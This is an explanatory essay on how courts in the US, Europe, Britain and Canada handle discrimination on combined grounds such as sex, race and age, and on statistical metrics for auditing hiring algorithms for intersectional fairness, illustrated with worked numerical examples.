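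The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case to introduce the term "intersectionality" in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). She argued that the court had measured sex discrimination by white women's experience and race discrimination by Black men's, so Black women were protected only where their experience matched one or the other.

Other courts had made what looks like the opposite mistake. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* (1983), a Black woman accused her employer of race and sex discrimination in promotions. The court would not let her represent all the women at the company, because she had complained as a Black woman and might not represent white women adequately. In *Payne v. Travenol*, the trial court found extensive racial discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant but gave a remedy only to Black women, reasoning that their interests conflicted with those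 of Black men.

Crenshaw saw that she might seem inconsistent, since she objected both when courts treated Black women as the same as other women and when they treated them as different. She answered by comparing discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, which may hit someone from one direction or from several at once. An employer may discriminate against a Black woman in a way that also affects white women, in a way that also affects Black men, in both ways together, or in a way that affects only Black women. If Crenshaw is right, an auditor needs to check fairness for sex and race separately as well as for combinations of them.

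### How American courts came to allow combined claims

The Supreme Court had accepted one kind of combined claim five years before *DeGraffenreid*. Martin Marietta refused to consider Ida Phillips for a job because she had children below school age, though it hired men with children that young. Women made up 70 to 75 per cent of applicants and 75 to 80 per cent of those hired, so an audit of selection rates by sex would have shown no disadvantage to women. The Court still held in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971) that Title VII does not permit one hiring policy for mothers and another for fathers, and it sent the case back to determine whether the company could justify the difference as an occupational requirement.

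A "sex-plus" claim alleges that an employer disadvantages only those women, or only those men, who have some second characteristic. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a Texas anti-poverty agency had promoted a Black man instead of Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman. The trial court considered race and sex separately and found no discrimination on either ground. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Texas, held that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women. This was a fairly easy step because Title VII already protected women with small children from this sort of treatment, even though having small children isn't a protected attribute. It would be odd to deny a woman the same protection because the second characteristic is her race.

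*Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994) went further in explaining why separate analysis fails. Maivân Lam, a woman of Vietnamese descent, had applied to direct a law school's programme in Pacific and Asian legal studies. The trial court treated the hiring committee's favourable view of an Asian man and a white woman as evidence against discrimination. The Ninth Circuit, which had decided *Moore* eleven years earlier, said that the committee's treatment of those two candidates did not settle Lam's claim, because Asian women face stereotypes that neither Asian men nor white women share.

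In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal trial court in Washington, D.C. accepted *Jefferies* but let plaintiffs combine only two protected attributes, because it feared that unlimited combinations would turn discrimination law into a "many-headed Hydra". Under that limit, an older Black woman would have to leave her race, sex or age out of a combined claim.

### Why age is in a separate statute

Congress considered adding age to the Civil Rights Act in 1964 but asked the Secretary of Labor for a study first. The resulting 1965 report found that employers usually turned older workers away because of mistaken assumptions about their abilities, and seldom out of dislike. Congress passed the ADEA as a separate statute in 1967.

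A claim that combines sex and race needs only one statute, but a claim that combines either of them with age seems to need two, which have different tests. The National Law Review reported that, partly for this reason, federal courts were mostly sceptical of women who claimed they faced discrimination specifically as older women. The first appeals court decision on whether such claims are allowed came in 2020, in *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk*.

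Affinity dismissed many employees of its Golden Mardi Gras casino in Colorado in January 2013. It was not shrinking the workforce and afterwards advertised 59 vacancies on Craigslist, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2022). Eight women and one man, all aged 40 or over, sued. The women argued under Title VII that Affinity had discriminated against women over 40, and all nine brought separate age claims under the ADEA.

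Affinity objected that the women were merging two statutes. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado and five nearby states, disagreed. Law Week Colorado's *10th Circuit Says Title VII Allows “Sex-Plus-Age” Claims* explains that the court relied on *Phillips*, where the second characteristic, like age, was not protected by Title VII. If an employer may not single out women with small children, it is hard to see why it may single out women over 40 merely because another law protects their age.

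The court also drew on *Bostock v. Clayton County*, in which the Supreme Court had held a few weeks earlier that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. In an example that Mondaq takes from *Bostock*, an employer that fires all Yankees fans does not discriminate by sex, but one that fires only its female Yankees fans does. HR Dive (2020) reported that the focus is on the individual, so an older woman need not show that the employer was biased against women in general. She has to show that it would have kept her if she had been a man.

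### Whom to compare, and whether statistics are enough

That test also determines the comparison group. As the law firm NT Lakis noted, the women in *Frappied* had to show that Affinity treated them worse than older men. The two groups share the "plus" characteristic, age, and differ only in sex.

For example, a hiring tool might screen 100 applicants in each of four groups and pass 60 younger men, 60 younger women, 50 older men and 30 older women. *Frappied* compares older women with older men, which gives an impact ratio of 30/50, or 0.60. The ADEA compares all older applicants, of whom 80 of 200 passed, with all younger ones, of whom 120 of 200 passed, which gives 0.67. Neither Title VII nor the ADEA is built to compare older women with younger men, because both sex and age differ between the two groups. An older woman might find that comparison more natural, and it gives a ratio of 0.50.

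American law splits an older woman's disadvantage into two parts. The employer must show business necessity to justify the gap between older women and older men, but needs only a reasonable factor other than age to justify the gap between older and younger applicants, even if the same feature of the same model caused both. Older Black women would presumably have to divide their claim in the same way, using Title VII to compare themselves with older white men and the ADEA for any disadvantage due to age. No single threshold on the total gap would match both defences.

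*Frappied* could still help rejected applicants in places where the ADEA doesn't. In Chicago and Atlanta, outside applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA, but Title VII covers applicants everywhere. The Tenth Circuit's reasoning does not bind courts in those cities. If they adopted it, an older woman could challenge the tool in this example, but an older man could not, even though the tool passed older men less often than younger men.

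The plaintiffs in *Frappied* relied heavily on statistics. Circuit Barrister's *Tenth Circuit* (2020), a law blog's summary, reports a chance of about 96 per cent that the pattern of dismissals was not random. (Strictly, a significance test measures how often chance alone would produce such a pattern, presumably about 4 per cent of the time here.) The court accepted this as enough to begin a disparate-impact claim for older women, but not a disparate-treatment claim, because a pattern may have other explanations and the women had alleged no further facts that pointed to sex bias.

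The appeals court sent the women's disparate-impact claim and both age claims back to the trial court, according to Justia's *Frappied v. Affinity Gaming Black Hawk, No. 19-1063 (10th Cir. 2020)*. It ruled only on whether the case could continue. A combined claim of disparate impact can therefore begin with statistics, but Affinity would still have the chance to dispute the figures and justify its choices.

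Small numbers are a more basic obstacle. After the court in *Moore* refused to let the plaintiff represent all women, she had to prove her case with figures for Black women alone. They had held between 0 and 2.2 per cent of first-level supervisory posts over three years. But promoting two Black women would have brought their share up to the expected average, and the court would not infer a disparate impact from so few people. Crenshaw pointed out that the figures for all women, which the court had barred the plaintiff from using, showed a large disparity.

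### Sequential, additive and intersectional discrimination

Legal writers commonly distinguish three ways a person's protected attributes can combine in a discrimination case.

Discrimination is sequential when it happens on separate occasions for separate reasons. An employer might refuse a woman a promotion in March because it wants a man, then refuse her a training course in September because it thinks she is too old. She has two ordinary claims, and a court can decide them separately.

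Additive discrimination, often called multiple discrimination, occurs when one decision disadvantages a person separately on two grounds. In a Romanian case, someone asked for male subordinates and also for younger ones, and the national equality council found sex discrimination in the first request and age discrimination in the second. A scoring model would also discriminate additively if it deducted two points from women and two from people over 50. Women over 50 would lose four points, and an auditor could find both deductions by checking each attribute on its own.

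Intersectional discrimination cannot be divided into separate penalties for each ground. If the model deducted four points only from older women, it would have no separate penalty for sex or for age. The plaintiffs in *DeGraffenreid* described a disadvantage of this kind, since the plant had employed both white women and Black men. Single-ground tests can deal with sequential and additive discrimination, so the dispute about combined claims is mostly about intersectional discrimination.

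Statutes do not use the labels consistently. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, found at least eight terms in a comparative study of its members. Georgian law defines "multiple discrimination" as discrimination based on a combination of characteristics, which is closer to what others call intersectional discrimination, while Icelandic law uses the phrase for both multiple and intersectional discrimination. The Council of Europe's *Preventing and Combating Intersectional Discrimination in Europe* recommends a two-part definition. The discrimination must rest on a combination of two or more grounds, and it must be "a qualitatively distinct form of discrimination" that reflects both shared and unique patterns of disadvantage. The second part agrees with Crenshaw. For example, Roma women may suffer some things that all women suffer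 and others that only Roma women do.

### The European Union: *Parris* and the pay directive

The EU's Court of Justice reached a conclusion similar to that of *DeGraffenreid* in *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016). David Parris, a lecturer, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension if he died first. The pension scheme paid one only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris turned 60 in 2006, but Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until 2011.

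No gay member born before 1951 could have met the condition under Irish law. Straight members of the same age could have married in time, and younger gay members still had time to register a partnership. The rule therefore excluded members who were both gay and above a certain age.

The Court considered the two grounds separately. It found no discrimination by sexual orientation, because the scheme applied the same age limit to everyone and EU law left it to Ireland to decide when to recognise same-sex partnerships. It found no unlawful age discrimination, because Directive 2000/78 lets occupational pension schemes set ages for entitlement. It then held that combining the grounds created "no new category of discrimination" where neither ground alone established discrimination. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court before it ruled, had reached the opposite conclusion.

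The Court could explain why the claim failed on each ground, but the two explanations together do not justify excluding older gay members, who had never had a chance to meet the age limit. An age limit that is defensible in general may be hard to defend when a particular group could not possibly meet it.

EU legislation has since moved away from *Parris* in one field, pay. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, defines pay discrimination to include discrimination based on a combination of sex and other protected grounds. Its preamble names women with disabilities, Roma women and young or elderly women among those at risk. It also states that courts may consider the combination when recognising discrimination, choosing a comparator, assessing proportionality, and setting compensation or penalties. The Council of Europe study calls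 this the most detailed recognition of intersectionality in EU legislation.

The directive covers only pay, and one of the combined grounds must be sex. It would not have helped Parris, whose grounds were age and sexual orientation. Its rule on combined grounds also does not require employers to collect data on attributes other than sex. A woman may therefore have a good legal claim that her employer underpays older Black women, but no figures to support it.

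### *FM v. Russia* and the survey of 46 states

The European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe, first found intersectional discrimination by that name on 10 December 2024, in *FM v. Russia*. The case concerned migrant women without legal status whose employers had exploited them through forced labour. They argued that the authorities had failed them because of bias about their gender, ethnicity and migrant status. The Court found that Russia had breached the ban on discrimination together with the ban on slavery and forced labour.

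The European Convention on Human Rights has an open list of protected grounds, so the Court did not face the problem of separate statutes. The ruling matters for the principle the Court accepted, but it offers little guidance on hiring software. The women complained about a state's response to crimes against them, and a selection process would raise different questions of proof.

The Council of Europe study compared the national laws of the 46 member states. Five states (Albania, Andorra, Belgium, North Macedonia and Spain) expressly address intersectional discrimination. Twenty-one, including three of those five, refer to discrimination on several grounds. Nine more have general wording that could cover it, and the study found no recognition in the remaining fourteen. That last figure is probably too high, because it includes Norway, whose 2017 equality act prohibits discrimination on the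 listed grounds "or combinations of these factors".

The wording of statutes was a poor guide to what courts do. Courts or equality bodies in twenty states had recognised discrimination on more than one ground in some cases, including in Poland, whose statutes do not mention it. An Irish tribunal let a young woman compare her pay directly with that of older men, without separate comparators for her age and her sex. Austrian courts expect a claimant to prove each ground separately, although Austrian law mentions multiple discrimination in its rules on compensation. The study concludes that how these claims are received may be a matter of luck.

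### Would one equality law solve the problem?

The Council of Europe study recommends that states consider a single equality law for all grounds or, failing that, adopt a common approach to combined grounds in their separate laws. A single law would remove the obstacle in *Frappied*, where the employer could argue that the plaintiffs had mixed two statutes. It would not by itself make the tests the same for every ground. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers all the main grounds but has a weaker rule for direct age discrimination.

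When a claim combines several grounds, a court might apply only the weakest protection, so that an employer who could justify treating older people worse could also justify treating older women worse. The study warns against this. German law already requires an employer who treats someone differently on several grounds to have a justification that covers all of them. A woman therefore keeps her protection against sex discrimination even if her age also played a part. Under this rule, a software maker would have to meet the strictest applicable test for every combined group, but could still rely on the weaker test for age alone.

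Britain also shows that a single statute need not protect combinations of characteristics. Section 14 of the Equality Act would allow a claim of direct discrimination on a combination of two protected characteristics, and the claimant would be compared with someone who has neither. But ministers announced in 2011 that they would not bring it into force, and the Council of Europe study lists it as not currently enforced. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to strengthen protection against dual discrimination, and the government asked for evidence on the subject in 2025. Even if section 14 were in force, an older Black woman would have to choose two of her three characteristics, and she could not use it to claim indirect discrimination.

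In the British case *Bahl v Law Society* (2004), the Court of Appeal required a tribunal that had considered an Asian woman's race and sex claims together to make separate findings on each. Other judges have been more flexible. The army required Tilern DeBique, a soldier from St Vincent and a single mother, to be available for duty at all hours, while immigration rules prevented a relative from coming to live with her to look after her child. British mothers could call on relatives, and foreign men in the army were less likely to be raising a child alone. In 2009 an appeal tribunal upheld the finding that the two rules together had put her at an unlawful disadvantage.

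Canada deals with combinations more directly. Since 1998 the Canadian Human Rights Act, which covers federal bodies and federally regulated employers, has counted a practice as discriminatory if it is based on "the effect of a combination of prohibited grounds". Race, sex and age are all prohibited grounds, and the provision does not limit a combination to two. Because it refers to "effect", it covers neutral practices as well as deliberate discrimination.

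Canada's border agency turned down Levan Turner, a Black man, for a permanent job. He complained of discrimination based on his race, his age and a perceived disability related to his weight. A tribunal dismissed the complaint without addressing the perceived disability. In 2012 the Federal Court of Appeal sent the case back, noting that a complaint that looks weak on each ground alone may show discrimination when a tribunal considers the grounds together. The court did not have to ask which statute each ground came from.

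### Does recognising combinations create unlimited classes?

The judges in *DeGraffenreid* and *Judge v. Marsh* both worried about numbers, and the arithmetic partly bears them out. Take two sexes, the seven racial and ethnic categories that large US employers use in their federal reports, and two age groups, under 40 and 40 or over. Each attribute can also be left open, as it is when a claim concerns women of any race or age. Leaving out the group that contains everyone, the number of possible groups is

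$$(2+1)(7+1)(2+1) - 1 = 71.$$

Of these 71 classes, only 11 involve a single attribute, and the other 60 are combinations. Five age bands would raise the total to 143. The number of classes is finite, but it multiplies with each attribute a legislature adds.

The fear that combined claims give some people extra rights is a weak reason to reject them. Title VII protects individuals from discrimination because of their race or sex, and a combined claim by older Black women accurately describes whom the employer harmed without giving them rights that other people lack. Crenshaw observed that a white man who alleges reverse discrimination usually makes a combined claim too, since the employer may treat both white women and Black men well. She had found no court that rejected such a man's claim for combining race and sex.

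There is also little sign of a flood of claims on combined grounds. According to the Council of Europe, complaints on several grounds made up nearly 9 per cent of reports to Luxembourg's equality body between 2020 and 2022, and 3.9 per cent of those in a 2021 Portuguese report. Many of these were probably additive rather than intersectional. In the United States, plaintiffs with intersectional claims did not gain a "super-remedy". Rachel Kahn Best and colleagues found in 2011 that they won about half as often as plaintiffs who alleged a single ground, perhaps because their claims were weaker on average or because courts made them harder to prove.

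The limit of two grounds in *Judge v. Marsh* and in section 14 is convenient but has little other justification. An employer that rejects only older Black women harms them no less because the discrimination combines three grounds instead of two.

Courts can manage the number of combinations because each claimant names one and has to prove discrimination on that basis. A software maker testing its product before sale has no claimant to identify the relevant combination. To satisfy a single fairness standard for every combination, it would have to check all 71 groups, some of which may contain only a few applicants.

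## How can discrimination on combined grounds be measured?

A software maker with 71 groups to check cannot rely on clean results for sex, race and age separately, because selection rates can still differ widely between the combinations. In an invented example, a hiring tool screens 800 applicants, 100 from each of eight subgroups defined by sex, race (here only Black or white) and age (under 40, or 40 and over). The tool selects 40 people from each subgroup that has none or two of three traits (being a woman, being Black, and being 40 or over) and 20 from each subgroup that has one or all three.

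| Subgroup | Marks | Selected out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| White men under 40 | 0 | 40 |
| White women under 40 | 1 | 20 |
| Black men under 40 | 1 | 20 |
| White men 40 or over | 1 | 20 |
| Black women under 40 | 2 | 40 |
| White women 40 or over | 2 | 40 |
| Black men 40 or over | 2 | 40 |
| Black women 40 or over | 3 | 20 |

The tool selects 120 of the 400 women and 120 of the 400 men. It also selects 60 of the 200 Black women, 60 of the 200 older men, and 60 of the 200 people in every other two-attribute group. An auditor who checked all six single-attribute groups and all twelve two-attribute groups would find a selection rate of 30 per cent in each, and so an impact ratio of 1.00. Only a breakdown by all three attributes shows that older Black women are selected at half the rate of older Black men, a ratio of 0.50.

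In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) described a two-attribute case in which a hypothetical classifier accepts only Black men and white women, and so accepts half of each sex and half of each race. They used "fairness gerrymandering" for systems that look fair on each attribute but not on the combinations, and they found such violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. Duong and Conrad (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, showed the same pattern with four people. An old man and a young woman succeed, while an old woman and a young man fail. The largest gap in success rates is 0 for age and for sex, but 1, the maximum, for the two combined. When the pattern involves three attributes, an auditor who checks every pair also misses it.

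The measured disparity also depends on the comparator. Older Black women do half as well as older Black men, older white women or younger Black women, each of whom differs from them in one attribute. But they do exactly as well as older white men, who differ from them in both race and sex, so a lawyer who compared these two groups under Title VII would find no disparity.

Single-attribute figures can even show the opposite of the pattern within subgroups. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a hypothetical university that admits 93 per cent of gender A and 87 per cent of gender B among applicants of one race, and 73 and 69 per cent among applicants of the other. Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, at 78 per cent against 83, because most of its applicants belong to the race with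 the lower admission rate.

### Small gaps that multiply

The second invented example has no odd pattern in it. A tool selects women at 0.85 times the rate of men, Black applicants at 0.85 times the rate of white ones, and applicants aged 40 or over at 0.85 times the rate of younger ones. All three ratios pass the four-fifths rule. If the three effects are independent, the ratio for older Black women compared with younger white men is

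$$0.85 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 0.61.$$

If a tool's selection ratio is 0.85 for each of sex, race and age, and the ratios multiply, then a tool that selects 60 per cent of younger white men selects about 37 per cent of older Black women. Two attributes are enough to fail the four-fifths rule, which sets a threshold of 0.80, since 0.85 squared is 0.72. For the three-way combination to reach 0.80, three equal ratios would each have to be at least the cube root of 0.80, or about 0.93.

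The multiplication is exact when sex, race and age are unrelated, both among all applicants and among those selected. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) proved a similar result for any number of attributes, using the logarithms of the ratios, which add where the ratios multiply. They warned that real data almost never meet these conditions. In an actual applicant pool, the combined ratio could be better or worse than 0.61, and no one could tell which from the three single ratios.

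American law would probably split the 0.61 between its two statutes. The Title VII claim would compare older Black women with older white men (0.72), and the age claim would compare older applicants with younger ones (0.85).

### Four formulas for subgroups

The most direct measure divides the lowest subgroup selection rate by the highest. Writing $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid g)$ for the selection rate in group $g$, this worst-subgroup ratio is

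$$R = \frac{\min_g P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid g)}{\max_h P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid h)}.$$

In the first example, the ratio is 0.20/0.40, or 0.50. The measure extends the four-fifths rule to combinations of attributes. The selection rate for all women is a weighted average of the rates for the subgroups of women, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of them. If every full combination of sex, race and age passes, every pair and every single attribute must therefore pass too. With two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and two age groups, the maker can check 28 subgroups instead of 71 groups.

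Kearns and colleagues proposed a different measure, which takes account of a group's size. It multiplies the group's share of all applicants, $P(g)$, by the distance between its selection rate and the overall rate. A tool passes if the result stays within a chosen limit $\gamma$ for every group on the auditor's list:

$$P(g) \times \left| P(\hat{Y}=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid g) \right| \leq \gamma.$$

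Each subgroup in the first example contains one-eighth of the applicants, and its selection rate is 10 percentage points from the average, so the weighted gap is 0.125 × 0.10 = 0.0125. The formula weights the gap by subgroup size because an auditor cannot reliably estimate a selection rate from a handful of people, and the weighting lets the auditor disregard very small groups.

Foulds and colleagues deliberately left the weight out. Their measure, differential fairness, limits the ratio between any two subgroups $g$ and $h$, for rejections as well as selections:

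$$e^{-\varepsilon} \leq \frac{P(\hat{Y}=y \mid g)}{P(\hat{Y}=y \mid h)} \leq e^{\varepsilon} \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

The score is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which this holds, and zero means the rates are identical. In the first example, one subgroup's chance of selection is twice another's, so $\varepsilon$ is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. A four-fifths threshold corresponds to 0.22. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) notes that the measure covers every subgroup regardless of size, and that later researchers adapted it to error rates, including equalised odds.

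Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, concerns the accuracy of scores. If the score $S$ is a predicted probability of success, it requires roughly that

$$\left| P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\, g) - s \right| \leq \alpha$$

for every score $s$ and every group $g$ in a large collection, where $\alpha$ is a small tolerance. Ordinary calibration would let a lender give everyone in a poor community the same low score, as long as it matched the community's average repayment rate. The reliable borrowers there would suffer. Multicalibration prevents this if a reasonably simple computation could pick those borrowers out from the data, and they form a large enough group.

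Multicalibration cannot be assessed in the first example because we have no information about how well anyone would have done the job. A multicalibrated tool could produce those selection rates if the recorded performance of the eight subgroups differed in the same odd-and-even pattern. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their measure does not address unfair data. If supervisors had underrated older Black women for years, a tool that accurately reproduced those ratings would pass.

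### Why the measures disagree

The table applies the first three measures to four tools. The weighted gap shown is the largest found for any single attribute, any pair of attributes or the combination of all three. Each tool has equal numbers of applicants in the eight subgroups.

| Tool | Worst-subgroup ratio | Weighted gap | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example: 40 or 20 per cent, by marks | 0.50 | 0.0125 | 0.69 |
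| Second example: three ratios of 0.85, top rate 60 per cent | 0.61 | 0.0200 | 0.49 |
| Selects 33.3 per cent of men, 26.7 per cent of women, no other gaps | 0.80 | 0.0167 | 0.22 |
| Selects 98 per cent of men, 96 per cent of women, no other gaps | 0.98 | 0.0050 | 0.69 |

The first tool is the worst of the four on the worst-subgroup ratio, but on the weighted gap it is better than the third, which just meets the four-fifths rule. The third tool's gap is much smaller, but it affects all women, who are half of the applicants, while the first tool's gaps appear only in subgroups that are each one-eighth of the applicants.

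Weighting by group size hides more of the disparity when the disadvantaged group is a small minority. Foulds and colleagues imagined a system that gives a favourable decision to 80 per cent of a majority and 10 per cent of a minority. If the minority makes up half the population, the weighted gap is 0.175. If it makes up 1 per cent, the weighted gap falls to 0.007, although its members still have only a 10 per cent chance of a favourable decision. On a standard set of US census records, they found that an ordinary classifier had a weighted gap of only 0.041 but an $\varepsilon$ of 1.65, meaning that one subgroup's chance of some outcome was about five times another's.

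The first and last tools score equally badly on differential fairness, because it counts a doubled chance of rejection the same as a halved chance of selection, and the last tool rejects women at twice the rate of men. The four-fifths rule compares only selection rates, so an $\varepsilon$ limit of 0.22 is stricter than the rule it is meant to match.

Size weighting is the hardest of these choices to reconcile with the law. Title VII protects individuals, and an older Black woman's claim is no weaker because few older Black women applied. The worst-subgroup ratio is closer to existing practice, but chance can easily inflate it when subgroups are small. Molina and Loiseau suggested a compromise that allows large gaps if they are rare. They argued that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand could count as fair to an extent. That may be sensible for a company choosing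 between models, but the person discriminated against could still sue.

### Do these measures detect intersectional discrimination?

A low subgroup rate can result from separate penalties that add up, or from a penalty on the combination alone. The law distinguishes the first, additive discrimination, from the second, intersectional discrimination. *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, 2025) tested whether fairness metrics reflect this distinction.

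They used two attributes, gender and race. Let $P_{11}$ be the selection rate for Black women, $P_{10}$ for white women, $P_{01}$ for Black men and $P_{00}$ for white men. The interaction term is

$$\Delta = P_{11} - P_{10} - P_{01} + P_{00}.$$

If being a woman lowers the rate of favourable outcomes by 10 percentage points, being Black lowers it by another 10, and being a Black woman lowers it by exactly 20, the interaction between sex and race is zero. Kanubala and Valera define additive discrimination as an effect of each attribute with no interaction, and intersectional discrimination as an interaction with no separate effect of either attribute. They call it compounded discrimination when both separate effects and the interaction are present.

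They then generated five datasets of 10,000 fictitious loan applications, assigning each applicant a gender and a race at random with equal probability. Gender and race could influence education and income, and through them savings, the size and length of the loan, and finally approval. Three coefficients set how strongly gender, race and the product of the two affected the result. The last column of the table ranks the datasets from lowest to highest by their scores on the metrics.

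| Dataset | Gender | Race | Gender × race | Rank of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Single attribute | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Intersectional | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 3 |
| Additive | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 4 |
| Compounded | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.18 | 5 |

The scores came from four metrics: 1 minus the worst-subgroup ratio, the size-weighted gap, slift and elift. Slift compares a subgroup's approval rate with another subgroup's, and elift compares it with the overall rate. The additive dataset scored higher than the intersectional one on all four, and Kanubala and Valera concluded that metrics described as intersectional respond more to additive bias than to interaction.

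Every score rose when the separate effects were removed and the interaction was gradually strengthened, and rose in much the same way when the interaction was removed and the separate effects were strengthened. The metrics therefore respond to interaction, but one cannot tell from a given score which kind of bias produced it.

They also trained a simple logistic regression model on three-quarters of each dataset and applied eight metrics to its predictions for the rest. These included a version of differential fairness and several comparisons of error rates. The model was 93.6 to 94.6 per cent accurate across the five datasets, so poor predictions do not explain the results. The scores were again higher on datasets with additive bias. A few metrics, including the gap in false-positive rates, showed a disparity even for the model trained on unbiased data.

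The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks because Kanubala and Valera published the scores only as charts, after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 across the datasets. Rescaling turns the lowest score into zero whatever it was before, so the charts can't confirm that the metrics are zero when there is no bias. They also don't show how large the original gaps were. If the additive data simply contained bigger differences between subgroups, higher scores from a metric that measures differences would be correct.

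The intersectional dataset doesn't quite fit their definition, either. They coded gender as 1 for women and race as 1 for Black applicants, with 0 for everyone else, so the product of the two is 1 only for Black women. A coefficient on that product directly changes only Black women's approval rate, but that also shifts the average rates for all women and all Black applicants. Gender and race then each show an effect of their own, which the definition rules out.

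Their more important conclusion, that the metrics mix up the two kinds of bias, does not depend on the simulation. Two hypothetical tools, each applied to four subgroups of equal size, illustrate the problem. The first selects 40 per cent of white men, 30 per cent of white women, 30 per cent of Black men and 20 per cent of Black women. The second selects 40 per cent of white men and Black women, and 20 per cent of white women and Black men. Both have a worst-subgroup ratio of 0.50, a weighted gap of 0.025 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.69, although the first tool's bias is purely additive (an interaction term of zero) and the second's is purely intersectional (an interaction term of 0.40).

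An auditor can tell the two tools apart by also reporting the ordinary impact ratios. The ratio for women compared with men is 0.71 for the first tool and 1.00 for the second. A woman rejected by the first could bring a sex claim without mentioning race, while a white woman rejected by the second would need a combined claim.

An auditor could also report the interaction term, but whether there is an interaction can depend on whether one compares rates by subtracting or dividing. In the tool with ratios of 0.85, the rates for the four younger subgroups are 60, 51, 51 and 43.35 per cent. The ratios show no interaction, but the term is 0.0135 because it is calculated from differences. The term can also be zero for every pair of attributes, as in the example with the marks, where an auditor would need a three-way version to find anything.

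Kanubala and Valera recommend causal methods, which are meant to estimate how much of a gap comes from each attribute and how much from the combination. Those estimates would help a court decide which defence applies to which part of an older woman's disadvantage. An employer that only wants to know whether some subgroup is doing badly can manage without causal methods.

### Kong's criticism

Most computer scientists consider a system intersectionally fair if some statistic is roughly equal across subgroups. In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, the philosopher Youjin Kong (2022) objects to this approach, arguing that intersectionality is about how forms of oppression such as racism and sexism work together, and that dividing people into smaller categories doesn't address this.

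One of her examples is face recognition, where commercial systems made errors on 20.8 to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but on less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The training images contained few darker-skinned women, perhaps because the people who collected them pictured a typical human as white or male, and the companies employed few people likely to notice. Equal error rates would leave those causes in place. *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* (Vethman, Smit and colleagues, 2025) adds that equal error rates may matter little to a Black woman profiled by the police if she has no real way to contest a mistake.

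Kong also asks where the splitting should stop. Thirty binary attributes produce more than a billion subgroups, many of them empty, and the logical end of splitting is a group of one person. But if researchers keep only subgroups large enough for reliable statistics, they choose whom to protect on grounds unrelated to justice. The smallest groups may be small because of past exclusion. Kong calls this another form of gerrymandering, which fairly describes what size weighting permits.

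Kong's third argument is that equal rates can themselves be unfair. If 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy programme and it admits a third of each group, it takes 10 white men and 1 Black woman, which leaves the makeup of the field unchanged. Kong thinks that fairness may require admitting two or all three of the women.

These arguments refute the claim that equal subgroup rates make a system fair. But the maker of a hiring tool needs to establish only that the tool does not break the law, and the law already limits the possible subgroups by listing the attributes it protects. Kong replies that the list may omit people who deserve protection, as American law long omitted gay and transgender people. That is a good reason to change the list, but it doesn't help a regulator who has to apply the present one.

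A regulator also needs something to measure. Kearns and colleagues point out that anyone with the decisions and the group labels can in principle check whether those decisions meet a statistical definition of fairness, without making assumptions about the population. Nobody can check a hiring tool's relation to structural oppression in that way. Researchers who followed Kong have mostly offered guidance on working practices. Vethman and colleagues recommend interdisciplinary teams and shared control with affected communities, among other things. Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) set out ten desiderata in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* and accept that some systems should not be deployed at all, but they deliberately avoid fixed tests. An employer could follow all this advice and still not know whether its tool rejects older Black women at twice the rate of everyone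 else.

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2024) treat verification as part of the problem. They set out what a measure of intersectional fairness should achieve and propose a simple statistical test, because they think a standard has to cope with groups too small to compare easily.

Kong's criticism still applies where the data lack a category altogether. She cites a nonbinary traveller's account of airport body scanners, whose operators had to press a button for male or female. Either choice could set off an alarm, because the traveller's body matched neither template. No subgroup metric could have found a higher false-alarm rate for nonbinary passengers, because the system didn't record anyone as nonbinary. A hiring tool that stores sex as one of two values, or race as one of seven, likewise lacks the data to measure how it treats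 people outside those categories.

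## Can one model be made fair by sex, race and age together?

Correcting a hiring tool that disadvantages older applicants can create another gap. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job: 300 women and 200 men under 40, and 100 women and 400 men aged 40 or over. The table shows the share of each group the tool selects before and after the correction.

| | Women under 40 | Men under 40 | Women 40 or over | Men 40 or over | Sex ratio | Age ratio |
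|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 36% | 48% | 18% | 24% | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| After | 27% | 36% | 27% | 36% | 0.75 | 0.89 |

At first the tool selects 126 of the 400 women (31.5 per cent) and 192 of the 600 men (32 per cent), so an auditor sees almost no difference by sex. But it selects 40.8 per cent of younger applicants and only 22.8 per cent of older ones. The maker then sets one selection rate for women of all ages and another for men of all ages. The ratio of the older applicants' selection rate to the younger applicants' rises above four-fifths, but the ratio of the women's rate to the men's falls below it, and the tool selects 18 fewer women than before.

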